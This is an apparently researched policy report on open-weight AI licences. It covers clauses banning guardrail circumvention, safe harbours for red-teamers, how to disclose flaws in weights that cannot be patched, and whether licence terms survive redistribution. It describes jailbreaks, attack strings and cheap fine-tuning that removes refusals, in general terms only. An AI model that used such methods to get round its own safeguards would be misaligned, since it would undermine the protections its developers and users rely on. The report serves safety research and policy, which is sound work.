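By 28 April 2025, NVIDIA had added a clause to the licence that automatically ended the rights of anyone who bypassed, disabled or reduced the efficacy of a safety guardrail in the model. NVIDIA softened the clause on 24 October 2025, and a user now loses their rights under the licence only if they do so "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case".

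About seven weeks later, NVIDIA (2025) left the clause out of a new licence for its Nemotron models, and NVIDIA (2026) left it out of the Open Model Agreement released on 2 April 2026. Both licences are irrevocable, and the only stated ground for ending them is a patent or copyright lawsuit by the user over the model or, in some cases, its outputs.

The texts can be compared by applying each to the same hypothetical study. A university downloads an NVIDIA model and writes prompts that try to get past its refusals. It then trains 20 copies, on a computer that only the project team can access, to see how quickly the refusals disappear. Finally, it uses the results to build and publish a version with stronger refusals.

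| Licence text | Attacking with prompts | Training weakened copies | Publishing the tougher version |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| April 2025 | Probably ends the licence if an attack works | Ends the licence if the refusals weaken | Forbidden once the licence has ended |
| October 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed if the licence survives the tests |
| Nemotron, December 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
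| Open Model Agreement, April 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Under the April 2025 text, the university keeps its licence while its attacks fail, because a failed attack bypasses nothing. Once it finds a flaw, it loses the right to use the model, just when it needs to confirm the flaw and start work on a fix.

That clause could also apply to people who weren't testing anything. If B replaced NVIDIA's refusal training with a stronger version of its own, NVIDIA could argue that B had disabled the original guardrail. The clause also didn't require intent, so a hospital that fine-tuned the model on medical notes might accidentally weaken the model's refusals and lose the licence without realising.

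The October text solves most of B's problem, because B has replaced the old guardrail with a new one. However, a different kind of safeguard, such as a classifier in place of refusal training, still may not count as "substantially similar".

The university has a harder case. It could argue that a locked computer is an appropriate guardrail for a study with no outside users, because NVIDIA's definition of a guardrail includes security and authentication mechanisms. NVIDIA could reply that a lock is nothing like refusal training. The university could not satisfy NVIDIA by restoring similar refusals to the weakened copies, because that would defeat the purpose of the study.

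The penalty may also extend beyond the model in the study. Under both 2025 texts, a user who sues over an NVIDIA model loses the licence for that model only, whereas a user who bypasses a guardrail loses "your rights under this Agreement". Read literally, this could cover every model the user holds under the same agreement. NVIDIA also treats an organisation and everything it controls as one user, so a test in one university laboratory might also end the right of the university's hospital to use its model.

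NVIDIA doesn't explain in these texts why it dropped the clause. In *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license*, the Reddit user JockY reports that the company also moved an already released model to the licence without the clause. JockY welcomes the end of "rug-pull clauses", presumably meaning terms that could take a model away from people who had built on it. This is one pseudonymous post, but it suggests that the clause worried ordinary developers as well as safety researchers.

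NVIDIA has since gone further, releasing Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026 and *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) in August under the permissive OpenMDW 1.1. Models still under the 2025 licences keep the guardrail clause unless NVIDIA relicenses them.

### The Llama and Gemma policies

Meta introduced its ban with Llama 3.2. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and the *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy* do not mention getting around a model's safeguards. The *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which accompanies the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (25 September 2024), forbids any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Meta kept the same wording for Llama 4.

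The word "intentionally" protects the hospital that weakens a model by accident, but not the university. Meta's policy for Chameleon, another of its models, contains an almost identical ban without that word, so the hospital would be less protected under it.

Meta also forbids people to "facilitate" such actions, which could affect publication. If the university's paper gave the exact method for removing Llama's refusals, Meta could argue that the paper helped others do so. NVIDIA's clause applied only to the user who did the tampering. Meta does ask users to report bugs and risky content, but someone who reports a way to bypass the refusals may have to admit to breaking the policy.

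Google went further in its Gemma policy of February 2024 by forbidding "attempts" to override or circumvent safety filters. A tester could therefore breach the policy with an attack that failed. Google also forbids users from intentionally driving Gemma to act against the policy, which fairly describes most red-teaming with prompts. The policy exempts scientific work only from its ban on sexually explicit content, so a lawyer could infer that Google meant the other bans to cover researchers. Google makes the policy part of the Gemma licence, so these bans are legal terms.

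Researchers could reasonably argue that these bans don't cover a careful test on a private computer. Google lists its ban under "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities", and Meta lists its own under violations of "the law or others' rights", and such a test need not involve any of these. But both companies introduce their lists with the word "including", which could mean that they regard any circumvention as dangerous or wrongful. Asking Meta for permission may suit a university planning one large study, but it would slow down a tester who wants to try a new attack on ten models in an afternoon.

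Google's and Meta's newest models avoid the problem. *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (Seroter, 2026) announced the release of Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 on 2 April 2026. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) praises the licence for its "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development". Meta released Muse Glimmer under the same licence in August. The older bans still matter because people still use the older models, and testers need those models to see whether safeguards are improving.

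### What deterred people from testing hosted models

The best evidence that company terms can deter testing comes from hosted models. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues wrote that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent tests for most sensitive flaws. Researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning or justification, an artist who had investigated whether its image generator reproduced existing works. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in fees.

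Such terms can change research without stopping it. Longpre and colleagues warn that researchers may choose milder tests, such as attacks that produce text instead of more disturbing images. Researchers may also share findings only with close contacts, or publish them late. These observations come from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do safety research, so they leave out anyone the terms had deterred entirely and cannot show how common the problem was.

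Open weights avoided much of this trouble. Longpre and colleagues found that most of the testing concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's models such as Llama 2, which researchers could download and attack without an account for Meta to suspend. Llama 2 had restrictive terms, and Longpre and colleagues note that Meta could revoke access to it at its discretion. Its popularity with testers is therefore evidence that restrictive licences don't keep them away. But the study came out before Llama 3.2 and NVIDIA's guardrail clause, so it can't show how testers responded to those bans.

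Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer researchers a safe harbour with two parts:

- **Legal protection.** The company promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It also waives any terms of use that would prohibit the research.
- **Account protection.** The company makes reasonable efforts not to suspend such testers, and gives those it does suspend a transparent way to appeal.

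Universities or non-profit organisations could decide who qualifies for access, so that companies could not favour friendly researchers. Companies would also not have the final say on whether someone had acted in good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves in their existing security programmes. The protection would not cover criminal liability, which a company cannot waive.

Of this, mainly the waiver would help someone testing downloaded weights. They have no account to lose, and a law against unauthorised access to computers is of little concern when the computer is their own. Longpre and colleagues drafted the waiver to cover a company's "Terms of Use and Usage Policies", which should include the bans in the Llama and Gemma policies. NVIDIA put its ban in the licence itself, so a waiver for its models would have to mention the licence as well.

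### Do today's safe harbours cover downloaded weights?

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, but other companies moved more slowly. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) concluded that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection, although it drew on the 2024 comparison by Longpre and colleagues.

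OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety researchers free credit, usually up to $1,000, but their standard usage policies still applied, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). The indicator also counts public weights as a form of deep access for safety researchers. That is technically correct, but it doesn't establish whether the licence allows the tests.

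The most developed safe harbour comes from HackerOne, which runs programmes in which organisations invite outsiders to find security flaws. HackerOne (2026) launched a version for AI research in January. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers, to give them limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support them if someone else sues. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide mentions attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. It also advises organisations not to decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, much as Longpre and colleagues had asked.

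Organisations must opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, while its older safe harbour for security research is on by default in every new programme.

It is doubtful that this protection extends to downloaded weights, because the safe harbour applies only to AI systems "owned or controlled by the adopting organization". Under NVIDIA's 2025 licences, for example, NVIDIA owns the original model while users own the derivatives they make, subject to NVIDIA's underlying rights. The university's original download might qualify, but its 20 weakened copies might not. Each programme also sets its own scope, so a company could remove the doubt by listing its published weights there and stating that good-faith testing will not end anyone's licence.

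Other companies' wording also fits downloaded models poorly. IBM (2025) defines the research it protects as "accessing a computer" to look for security flaws, and OpenAI invites reports of flaws in "our systems". A model running on the tester's own machine doesn't clearly match either description. A search found no safe harbour that plainly covers downloaded weights, though companies may give individual researchers permission privately. Testers using a model under Apache 2.0 or OpenMDW need a safe harbour less, because those licences don't forbid the tests.

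### Do guardrail clauses deter research on open weights?

The evidence on open-weight licences is mostly indirect. The suspensions that Longpre and colleagues report all involved hosted services. Direct evidence would be hard to collect because a university that drops a study on its lawyers' advice has little reason to announce it. In the closest case, the Aegis 2.0 researchers chose not to use the WildGuard classifier because of a licence restriction, but that restriction may have had nothing to do with guardrails.

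These clauses have not stopped people from removing guardrails, since many models with their refusals removed are available online. Use policies in general have the same weakness. After Reuters reported in late 2024 that the Chinese military had used Llama models, Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and broke its policy. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* responded that the policy "has no teeth" because Meta had already released the weights.

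Guardrail clauses therefore probably restrain cautious institutions more than anonymous users. This is an inference from their incentives, not a measured result. A university publishes under its own name and describes what it did, so its paper documents the breach. It may also need the licence to use the same model in other projects. Someone who uploads a model with its guardrails removed under an invented name has much less to lose, and can download the original again if the licence ends.

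Bans on removing guardrails may also discourage publication more than testing. Meta cannot see what happens on a private computer, so it would normally learn of a study only when the results came out. A laboratory worried about breaching the licence could run the tests, find that the model's refusals fail, and tell nobody. It would then know to avoid the model, but other users would keep using it without knowing about the problem.

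The deterrent effect may be small. A company that sued a university for finding a flaw would attract bad publicity and gain little, and its claim might also fail if copyright doesn't protect weights. Testers who dislike the terms can also choose another model, since most popular open-weight models have permissive licences. The ban would then divert research without reducing it. People who use the restricted model would be worse off because fewer outsiders would have tested it, although they would still benefit from findings that apply to several models.

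Any deterrent effect should be measurable. If NVIDIA did move a released model to a licence without the guardrail clause, researchers could count the robustness studies of that model before and after the change and compare the trend with similar models whose licences stayed the same. Comparing Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.2 would be less reliable, because the models differ as well as the policies.

A company can discourage unsafe products without taking this risk. Its clause could forbid people to deploy or distribute a model with weakened safeguards, but allow them to weaken private copies for testing and publish the results. The university could keep its 20 copies on the locked computer and share them with other researchers only if the company agreed. Some people would falsely claim to be doing research, but they can already ignore the existing clauses with little chance of getting caught.

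### When should a tester publish a flaw that nobody can patch?

Under the rules that Longpre and colleagues propose, testers report a flaw promptly and then keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The delay comes from software security, where it gives a company time to write a patch. It also makes sense for a hosted model, which the company can fix for every user at once. But a developer cannot recall published weights, so copies of the old version will still have the flaw when the confidentiality period ends.

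Delay can still be useful when deployers can add a defence. Suppose a tester finds a string of characters that makes A's model ignore its refusal training. C could protect its homework helper by blocking the string or screening the model's answers. If the tester tells only A, C remains exposed for three months without knowing it. If the tester publishes the string immediately, pupils can use it before C has installed a filter. The tester would do better to announce at once that the flaw exists, which versions have it and what kind of filter catches it, but hold back the string for a few weeks.

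If the tester finds that cheap fine-tuning removes the refusals, a filter won't help, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model and run it unfiltered. Delaying publication gives A time to make its next model more resistant but doesn't fix the current one. Meanwhile, governments and companies may overestimate how much protection the refusals offer. The tester should therefore publish the main result early, including roughly how much effort the removal took.

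There is less reason to publish the full recipe for an attack. In ordinary software, an attack loses most of its value once people install the patch. An attack on published weights remains useful for as long as someone keeps a copy, so the lack of a patch is also a reason for caution. The tester may need to withhold the recipe indefinitely if it would help people obtain instructions for making weapons, but might as well publish it in full immediately if it only makes a chatbot swear.

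Secrecy also has drawbacks, because other researchers can't check a result they can't reproduce, and B can't easily design a defence against an attack it has never seen. The tester could share the recipe with selected developers and researchers who agree to keep it private, but this would favour people with the right contacts, one of the problems Longpre and colleagues found in research on hosted models.

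Private warnings are also harder to deliver for open-weight models. The tester can write to A, but derivative models may have inherited the same flaw, and nobody has a reliable list of their makers. A public notice that doesn't explain how to exploit the flaw could reach developers whom neither A nor the tester knows about.

Testing before release avoids much of this difficulty, because the developer can fix the model before anyone else has a copy. Z.ai's two-week delay of the GLM-5.3 weights gave it time for such tests. A developer that waited longer and used more outside testers would lose some sales, but could prevent flaws that no disclosure policy can repair after release.

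## Do licence conditions survive redistribution, and can they be enforced?

A licence term can influence developers who know about it or could be sued for ignoring it. Often neither is true of developers using open-weight models, because people usually drop restrictive licence labels when they build on one another's work, and it is doubtful that a court would enforce many of the terms.

### How many labels survive?

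*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed licence labels through 232,270 chains, each made up of a dataset on Hugging Face, a model trained on it, and a GitHub application whose code loads that model. The study sorted the labels into categories and checked whether the dataset's category reappeared on the application.

Permissive licence labels survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every category with heavier obligations survived in fewer than 7%. Share-alike labels such as CC BY-SA, which the researchers counted separately from the GPL, survived in 739 of 15,678 chains (4.7%). These rates cover only the 87,639 chains in which the dataset, model and application all had a known licence. In the other 62.3% of chains, at least one of the three had no recognisable licence.

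Different types of licence are lost at different steps. Licences written for AI, such as OpenRAIL and the Llama licences, survived 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model but only 4.2% of those from model to application. StarCoder, a code-generating model, has such a licence, and 314 of its 321 applications with a known licence dropped it. The GPL and similar licences did the opposite, surviving 0.9% of the steps to a model and 39.0% of the steps to an application. Jewitt and colleagues point out that software developers have had tools for handling the GPL for decades, but have none for a clause that forbids surveillance.

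The 95.1% figure for permissive labels is weak evidence that developers check dataset licences. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, a related study by the same research group, permissive licences made up 91.1% of application licences in the sample. A permissive dataset licence would therefore usually match the licence of the application at the end of the chain, even if the application's developer had never looked at the dataset's licence.

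A few popular models also strongly influence the results. One, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has 21 listed training datasets and is used in 1,656 applications, so it alone could account for up to 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. Its publisher labelled it Apache 2.0, although three of the datasets have share-alike terms and nine have no stated licence.

### Why do other studies give different figures?

*From Hugging Face to GitHub*, from September 2025, reports that 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application broke the model's licence. This is compatible with a survival rate below 7%, because the 35.5% is a share of all links, while the survival rate is a share of AI-specific licences only. Suppose 100 applications each use one model, and 63 of the models have permissive licences while 37 have AI-specific ones. If 35 applications drop the AI-specific terms, 35% of all links break a licence,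 but only 2 of the 37 AI-specific licences, or about 5%, survive.

The 35.5% also depends on what counts as a breach. The researchers wrote their own compatibility rules, under which an application breaks an AI-specific licence if it carries only a permissive one. This pattern accounted for 84.9% of the breaches they found, and without it the rate would be about 5%. The rate was 3.2% under the rules of an EU licensing tool, which don't cover AI-specific terms, and 1.1% under rules from an earlier academic study.

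In both studies, almost all AI-specific labels disappear between model and application, with 0.4% surviving in the 2025 study and 4.2% in the 2026 one. The figures probably differ because the earlier study sampled popular models whether or not they listed their training data, while the later one included only models that did, and counted each model-to-application link once for every dataset behind the model.

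In February 2026, Jewitt and colleagues checked files, rather than labels, for the licence text and copyright notice that even permissive licences require people to pass on. Of 4,077 models with a permissive label, 95.8% lacked the full text. Even among 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, only seven had both the text and a notice. The researchers then traced 2,104 links to applications from the few models that had both. The application kept the notice in only 121 cases (5.75%).

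Developers who redistribute a model usually keep the permissive label but omit the notice that is the licence's main requirement. They seem more likely to do this for convenience than out of defiance, since Hugging Face lets publishers pick a licence from a list without adding the licence file. Copying a notice takes almost no effort, so if developers rarely do even that, they would probably comply less often with a duty to hand over refusal training or safety data, at least without someone to enforce it.

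### Does a missing label mean a broken licence?

These studies measure how licences are labelled, so they can't show whether people comply with them. An application's licence normally describes only the application's own code. For example, a program under Apache 2.0 may contain no weights and instead download StarCoder from Hugging Face, where the model's page states its licence. Some of the apparent losses of licence terms may therefore not be violations. Conversely, a company can keep every label in place and still use the model for something the licence forbids.

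Real licence conflicts are often easy to fix. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* describes a tool that could find a compatible licence for 86.4% of the applications in breach. The rest include cases that changing the application's licence cannot fix, such as a commercial product built on a non-commercial model.

The samples leave out most of Hugging Face. In the February audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models declared their training data, and researchers need that declaration to trace a chain back to a dataset. Developers who declare their training data may be more careful about licences than those who don't, or they may be more open about their mistakes.

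*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* tested whether missing licence labels distort estimates of how common incompatibilities are. The researchers trained a program to predict a model's licence from its configuration file and tags, then used it to fill in the missing labels. The share of licence sequences with an incompatibility rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. This is mildly reassuring, but the program learned from labelled models, so its predictions may repeat their patterns.

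### What happens when one model is built from another?

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) provide the best evidence on derivative models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared licences across 320,065 links between a parent model and its derivative. These links resemble developer B's fine-tuning of A's model more closely than links between models and applications do.

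The licence changed in 15.0% of these links, mostly from restrictive company licences to permissive or share-alike ones. Derivatives of Google's Gemma that changed licence most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though Google's terms require people to pass on its restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement.

The 85% figure averages over all licences, including the many permissive ones that developers have little reason to change. Some of the changes, such as from MIT to Apache 2.0, also remove no important restriction. The figure therefore doesn't show that 85% of restrictions survive each step.

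Derivative models also have shorter documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card is about half as long as its parent's, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that software wrote at least part of the text.

This could slow the spread of mitigations even where the licence allows everything. Suppose B's model card explains which dangerous requests the model refuses and which attacks still work. C fine-tunes B's model for homework questions and uploads it with an automatically generated card. The next developer gets weights that may still contain some of B's refusal training, but no information about that training's limits.

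Laufer and colleagues measured the length of the cards, not their safety content, and a short card can link to a detailed one. Even long cards may not help much. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields in the documentation of 75.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models, but the safety sections often gave only general warnings, with no details of how anyone had tested the model or what had gone wrong.

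### How quickly would a clause disappear?

If each re-release keeps a clause with probability *p*, the share of copies that still carry it after *n* re-releases is *p*ⁿ. The table uses two rates from the studies and a hypothetical rate of 95% for comparison.

| Chance of keeping the clause each time | After 1 re-release | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (invented) | 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
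| 85% (all licences, parent to derivative) | 85% | 72% | 61% | 44% |
| 55.8% (AI-specific licences, dataset to model) | 56% | 31% | 17% | 5% |

For half the copies to keep a clause after five re-releases, each re-release must have at least an 87% chance of keeping it. A flow-down clause therefore works only if nearly everyone complies, because one careless upload can remove the terms from every later copy made from it.

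The formula assumes that every re-release is equally likely to lose the licence, but in practice the risk varies. An AI-specific licence has a 55.8% chance of passing from dataset to model and a 4.2% chance of passing from model to application. If the two steps were independent, only 2.3% of these licences would survive both. The formula also ignores the possibility that a developer who finds no terms on C's model could look up A's original and read the licence there.

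A developer who downloads a model with a missing or incorrect licence label may still be bound by the original terms, depending on the law. If copyright protects the weights, the terms still apply, because anyone who copies the weights needs the original developer's permission and a redistributor cannot grant more rights than it received. If the terms bind only people who agreed to them, a developer who downloaded a mislabelled copy may have no obligations to the original developer.

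### Does copyright protect weights and outputs?

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright law probably protects neither a model's weights nor its outputs. The law requires a human author, and although developers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the individual weights. Copyright also excludes methods and systems, and weights serve mainly to make a model work. They cite scholars who raise similar doubts about Canadian and EU law.

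Copyright does protect compiled software, which also looks like a long string of numbers. Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from weights because a compiler translates code written by a person, whereas nobody writes the weights. This distinction seems fair, though no court has settled the question. McCabe's *Shadow Derivatives* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about weights and argues that their exclusion from copyright is deliberate, because it leaves useful methods free for competitors to use.

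A company might instead claim rights in something attached to the weights:

- **The training data.** Copyright can protect a creative selection of material, but developers typically gather and filter data automatically, and most of it belongs to other people. A company could argue that its model stores copies of text that the company owns. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any would, because authors make the same argument when they sue AI companies.
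- **The code that runs the model.** People wrote this, so copyright may well protect it. But users can usually run the weights with other software.

Model outputs are similarly hard to protect by copyright. The US Copyright Office does not register machine-generated material unless a person had enough creative control over it. Many companies also disclaim ownership of outputs or assign any rights to the user. If B publishes 5,000 refusals that a model wrote, the model's developer would therefore struggle to use copyright law to stop C from training on them.

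Copyright ordinarily protects text written by people, so share-alike terms have a firmer basis for a safety dataset of hand-written refusals than for the weights trained on it. Training on the dataset may still be lawful without permission.

### Can a contract fill the gap?

A contract can restrict things that copyright does not, but it binds only people who agree to it. US courts generally enforce terms that a user has to click to accept, but they are much less willing to enforce terms behind a link that the user had no reason to notice. Henderson and Lemley note that anyone downloading a Llama model from Meta's official repository must accept the licence, so Meta can reasonably argue that it has a contract with them.

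Redistribution makes licence terms harder to enforce as a contract. Suppose B accepts Meta's terms, fine-tunes the model and uploads the result without including the terms. Meta could claim that B broke the agreement, but C, who downloads B's version, never agreed to anything with Meta. Henderson and Lemley observe that people regularly re-upload models with licence terms changed or missing, and that some websites let visitors use a model without showing them any terms.

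A use policy published alongside an Apache licence, such as Alibaba's for Qwen, is weaker still, because users may never see it. Chae and colleagues add that Apache 2.0 lists every condition for redistribution, and following an outside policy is not one of them. A developer could therefore pass on every document the licence requires without telling the next recipient about Alibaba's policy.

A court may refuse to enforce even a valid contract because of pre-emption, the doctrine that US federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would give a company much the same control as copyright. Henderson and Lemley think pre-emption could defeat many claims based on AI terms. In an earlier draft of their article, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they noted that no court had directly considered how the limits of copyright apply to machine-written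 text. They expected pre-emption to apply anyway, as it does to facts in a book, which copyright also does not protect.

Henderson and Lemley expect licence terms that ban competition to be harder to enforce than terms that ban harmful use. US courts have refused to enforce copyright licences that owners used to suppress competition. In one case, the licence barred a customer from developing a competing product for 99 years. A company that relied on contract alone would avoid this copyright defence but could still face a challenge under competition law.

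This matters for safety work because a model-improvement ban also restricts competition, so it may be among the least enforceable terms. A ban on using the model for fraud is more likely to be enforceable. A cautious developer could still comply with the model-improvement ban to avoid a lawsuit, even if it believed the ban was unenforceable.

### Who would notice a breach?

To enforce a term, the licensor must first find out that someone has broken it. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking adherence to AI licences as "severely lacking". Software companies rely on automated scanning, manual review of code and reports from the public, but scanning reveals little about how people use a model.

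Ordinary licence scanners also miss many connections between AI projects because they read the standard files where developers list software components. A model's training data, if anyone declares it, appears in a tag on Hugging Face, and the only sign that an application uses the model may be a line of code on GitHub. Jewitt and colleagues found no tool that tracks licence terms across both sites.

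McDuff and colleagues think fingerprints and watermarks could eventually support enforcement. A fingerprint is a hidden pattern of behaviour that A can look for in a suspected copy, and a watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's outputs. Both would mainly show where a model came from, so A would still need evidence of what the user did with it. For now, McDuff and colleagues suggest a public forum where people can report violations.

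### What could a licensor win?

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no model developer had sought damages or an injunction in court to enforce such terms. The only enforcement they knew of was the suspension of some accounts. Suspension doesn't work against someone who already has the weights.

Ordinary open-source software licences have a stronger record of enforcement. In the February audit, Jewitt and colleagues cite a US decision, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, that treated open-source conditions as enforceable under copyright, and a 2024 French appeals court decision that awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for breaking the GPL. Their later study adds a 2023 Milan decision that a company had lost its permission to use some software because it broke the terms of a fairly permissive licence.

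These cases show that courts take free licences seriously, but all of them concerned code written by people. If copyright doesn't protect weights, A loses the copyright claim that those lawsuits depended on. A contract claim may also be worth little, because damages normally compensate for a loss, and A loses hardly any money if it gives its model away and C leaves out a notice. A court could order C to stop distributing the model, but existing copies would remain.

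### Can unenforceable terms still change behaviour?

Some lawyers give contracts more weight than Henderson and Lemley do. McCabe, who negotiated technology deals for large companies for twenty years, argues that AI vendors already use contracts to control what copyright doesn't protect. He thinks courts should look harder at terms that work like a substitute for copyright, but shouldn't reject these contracts wholesale. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, likewise argue that such terms have far-reaching effects even though very few users read them. Both works deal largely with hosted services, whose providers can cut customers off, whereas open-weight developers have much less power over their users.

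A developer can strengthen a contract by requiring each user to accept the terms before downloading the weights. Jewitt and colleagues recommend this to licensors who need compliance. It would give the developer a clear agreement with everyone who downloads from the official page, but not with people who get a copy elsewhere. For a safety classifier, the extra step could also deter some of the deployers the classifier was meant to help.

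Getting a model or dataset removed from a website can be faster than suing. In 2023 a Danish group representing copyright holders forced the withdrawal of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library that had circulated with an MIT licence label. A model's original developer could similarly ask Hugging Face to remove a derivative relabelled with a different licence. But the books were plainly under copyright, which is less clear for model weights, and developers had already trained models on Books3 before it was withdrawn.

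Reputation and legal caution probably influence companies more than lawsuits do. The Aegis 2.0 researchers avoided the WildGuard classifier because of licensing restrictions, though they reported no threat from its developers. Jewitt and colleagues report that more than 140 companies moved to an alternative version of Terraform, a tool for managing computer infrastructure, within six weeks of its licence change. In both examples, companies responded to terms they disliked by using something else.

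Weak enforcement therefore weakens duties to share more than it weakens prohibitions. A guardrail clause that no court would uphold can still deter a cautious university, but a company that wants to keep a better safeguard private has little reason to obey an unenforceable share-alike term. This is an inference from incentives, and some companies do comply out of principle. But it suggests that a licence that may be unenforceable could discourage safety work without making anyone share the results.

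Henderson and Lemley accept that developers will have fewer ways to prevent misuse if these terms fail, but they see good reasons for courts not to enforce many of the terms, because they can discourage honest research and limit competition. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid, since a statute applies whether or not the user saw a licence. For example, a lawsuit filed in August 2024 in the name of the people of California sought an injunction and civil penalties under the state's business law. The complaint described how people had modified openly available image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent.

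## Do mitigations spread when the licence asks for nothing back?

A licence that asks for nothing back lets anyone reuse a developer's work, but it doesn't make people who build a safeguard publish it, or make others install it. A developer may still do better with such a licence than with a duty to share, because those duties are so hard to enforce. In the best-documented case, Microsoft used one organisation's safety data to improve another's model and published the result under permissive terms, but few people seem to have downloaded it.

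### Microsoft's version of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence in January 2025, so Microsoft could retrain it and publish the new version without asking. Microsoft released its version, MAI-DS-R1, in April. It wanted MAI-DS-R1 to answer questions that DeepSeek-R1 blocked, such as those about Chinese governance, and to produce less harmful content.

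Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* model card describes two sources of training data. Ai2's public training set Tulu 3 supplied about 110,000 examples, nearly a quarter of the total, on safety and requests that a model should refuse. Microsoft supplied roughly 350,000 more, in several languages, on topics where people had reported bias.

Microsoft ran both sets of queries through DeepSeek-R1 to generate new reasoning and answers, according to its *MAI-DS-R1* entry in the Azure model catalogue. It probably did so because ordinary answers lack the written reasoning that a reasoning model needs to learn from. Ai2's questions were therefore easier to reuse than its answers.

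Microsoft tested the result in three ways:

- **General ability.** MAI-DS-R1 performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1 on public tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.
- **Blocked topics.** Microsoft used 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. It writes that the model "blocked 99.3% of samples", almost certainly meaning that the model answered them.
- **Harmful requests.** Microsoft took 320 queries from HarmBench, a public test set, and counted how often each model complied. It reports that MAI-DS-R1 did better than the original.

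The card also compares the model with R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the search company Perplexity had already retrained to answer blocked questions. Microsoft reports that its version unblocked as many prompts, gave more relevant answers and was less likely to comply with harmful requests. R1-1776 had become noticeably worse at mathematics in Chinese.

These are Microsoft's own results, and the harm test used only 320 queries. With a sample that small, chance alone can shift a measured rate by up to about five percentage points, so a narrow lead would be weak evidence. The test also doesn't show whether the new refusals survive further fine-tuning, which matters to anyone who wants to build on the model.

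### Who used Microsoft's version?

Microsoft lists an MIT licence for the model's FP8 version, which is smaller because it stores each weight less precisely, so anyone could sell, alter or host that version. Yet in October 2025 the main model's Hugging Face page showed only 284 downloads in the previous month, compared with over 3 million for gpt-oss-120b. None of the hosting companies linked to Hugging Face offered the model, although four users had asked for one to. The download count understates use because it leaves out people who used the model through Azure or downloaded a smaller version, but the model probably still wasn't popular.

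At least one outside developer, Unsloth, passed Microsoft's work on. Unsloth compresses models so that they run on cheaper machines, and it published *MAI-DS-R1-GGUF* with much of Microsoft's documentation. Permissive terms make this kind of redistribution easy. However, Casper and colleagues list compression among the changes that can weaken a model's safeguards, so a deployer would need to repeat the harm test on Unsloth's copy before relying on Microsoft's result.

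It is unclear whether DeepSeek took anything from MAI-DS-R1. DeepSeek had little reason to adopt the weights, because they combine the safety training with answers on politically sensitive subjects, which Microsoft warns could conflict with local laws. DeepSeek could have taken the safety examples without the political ones by getting them directly from Tulu 3. It probably couldn't have obtained Microsoft's 350,000 examples, which Microsoft describes as internally developed and seems not to have published.

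DeepSeek may also have learned from Microsoft's work without anyone noticing. The MIT licence requires a notice only from people who redistribute the material, so a developer that read the model card and copied the method would not have to credit Microsoft. Permissive terms therefore make it harder to measure how far a mitigation has spread.

Microsoft last gathered training data for the model in March 2025 and is not collecting more to update it, according to its December 2025 data summary (Microsoft, 2025). DeepSeek has since moved on to its V4 models. Someone who wanted the same improvements in V4 would have to recreate Microsoft's unpublished examples and then repeat the fine-tuning.

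A share-alike licence on DeepSeek-R1 would have changed little. Microsoft published the weights of its modified version anyway, and most such licences would not have required it to publish the training examples.

### Paying people to publish flaws

OpenAI offered money for publishing red-team findings, which no major licence seems to require. On 5 August 2025 it released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI launches red teaming* reports that on the same day the company opened a contest with a $500,000 prize fund for finding flaws in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. Most laptops and desktops with 16 GB of memory can run that model, so testers did not need a laboratory's equipment.

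The event listing *Red‑Teaming Challenge* asked each team for up to five previously unreported flaws, described in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them. Teams also had to publish an account of how they found the flaws, including their tools and lessons learned, and upload the findings as a dataset, though sharing code was optional. Another developer could then run the same prompts on its own model, which is much quicker than reconstructing an attack from a description.

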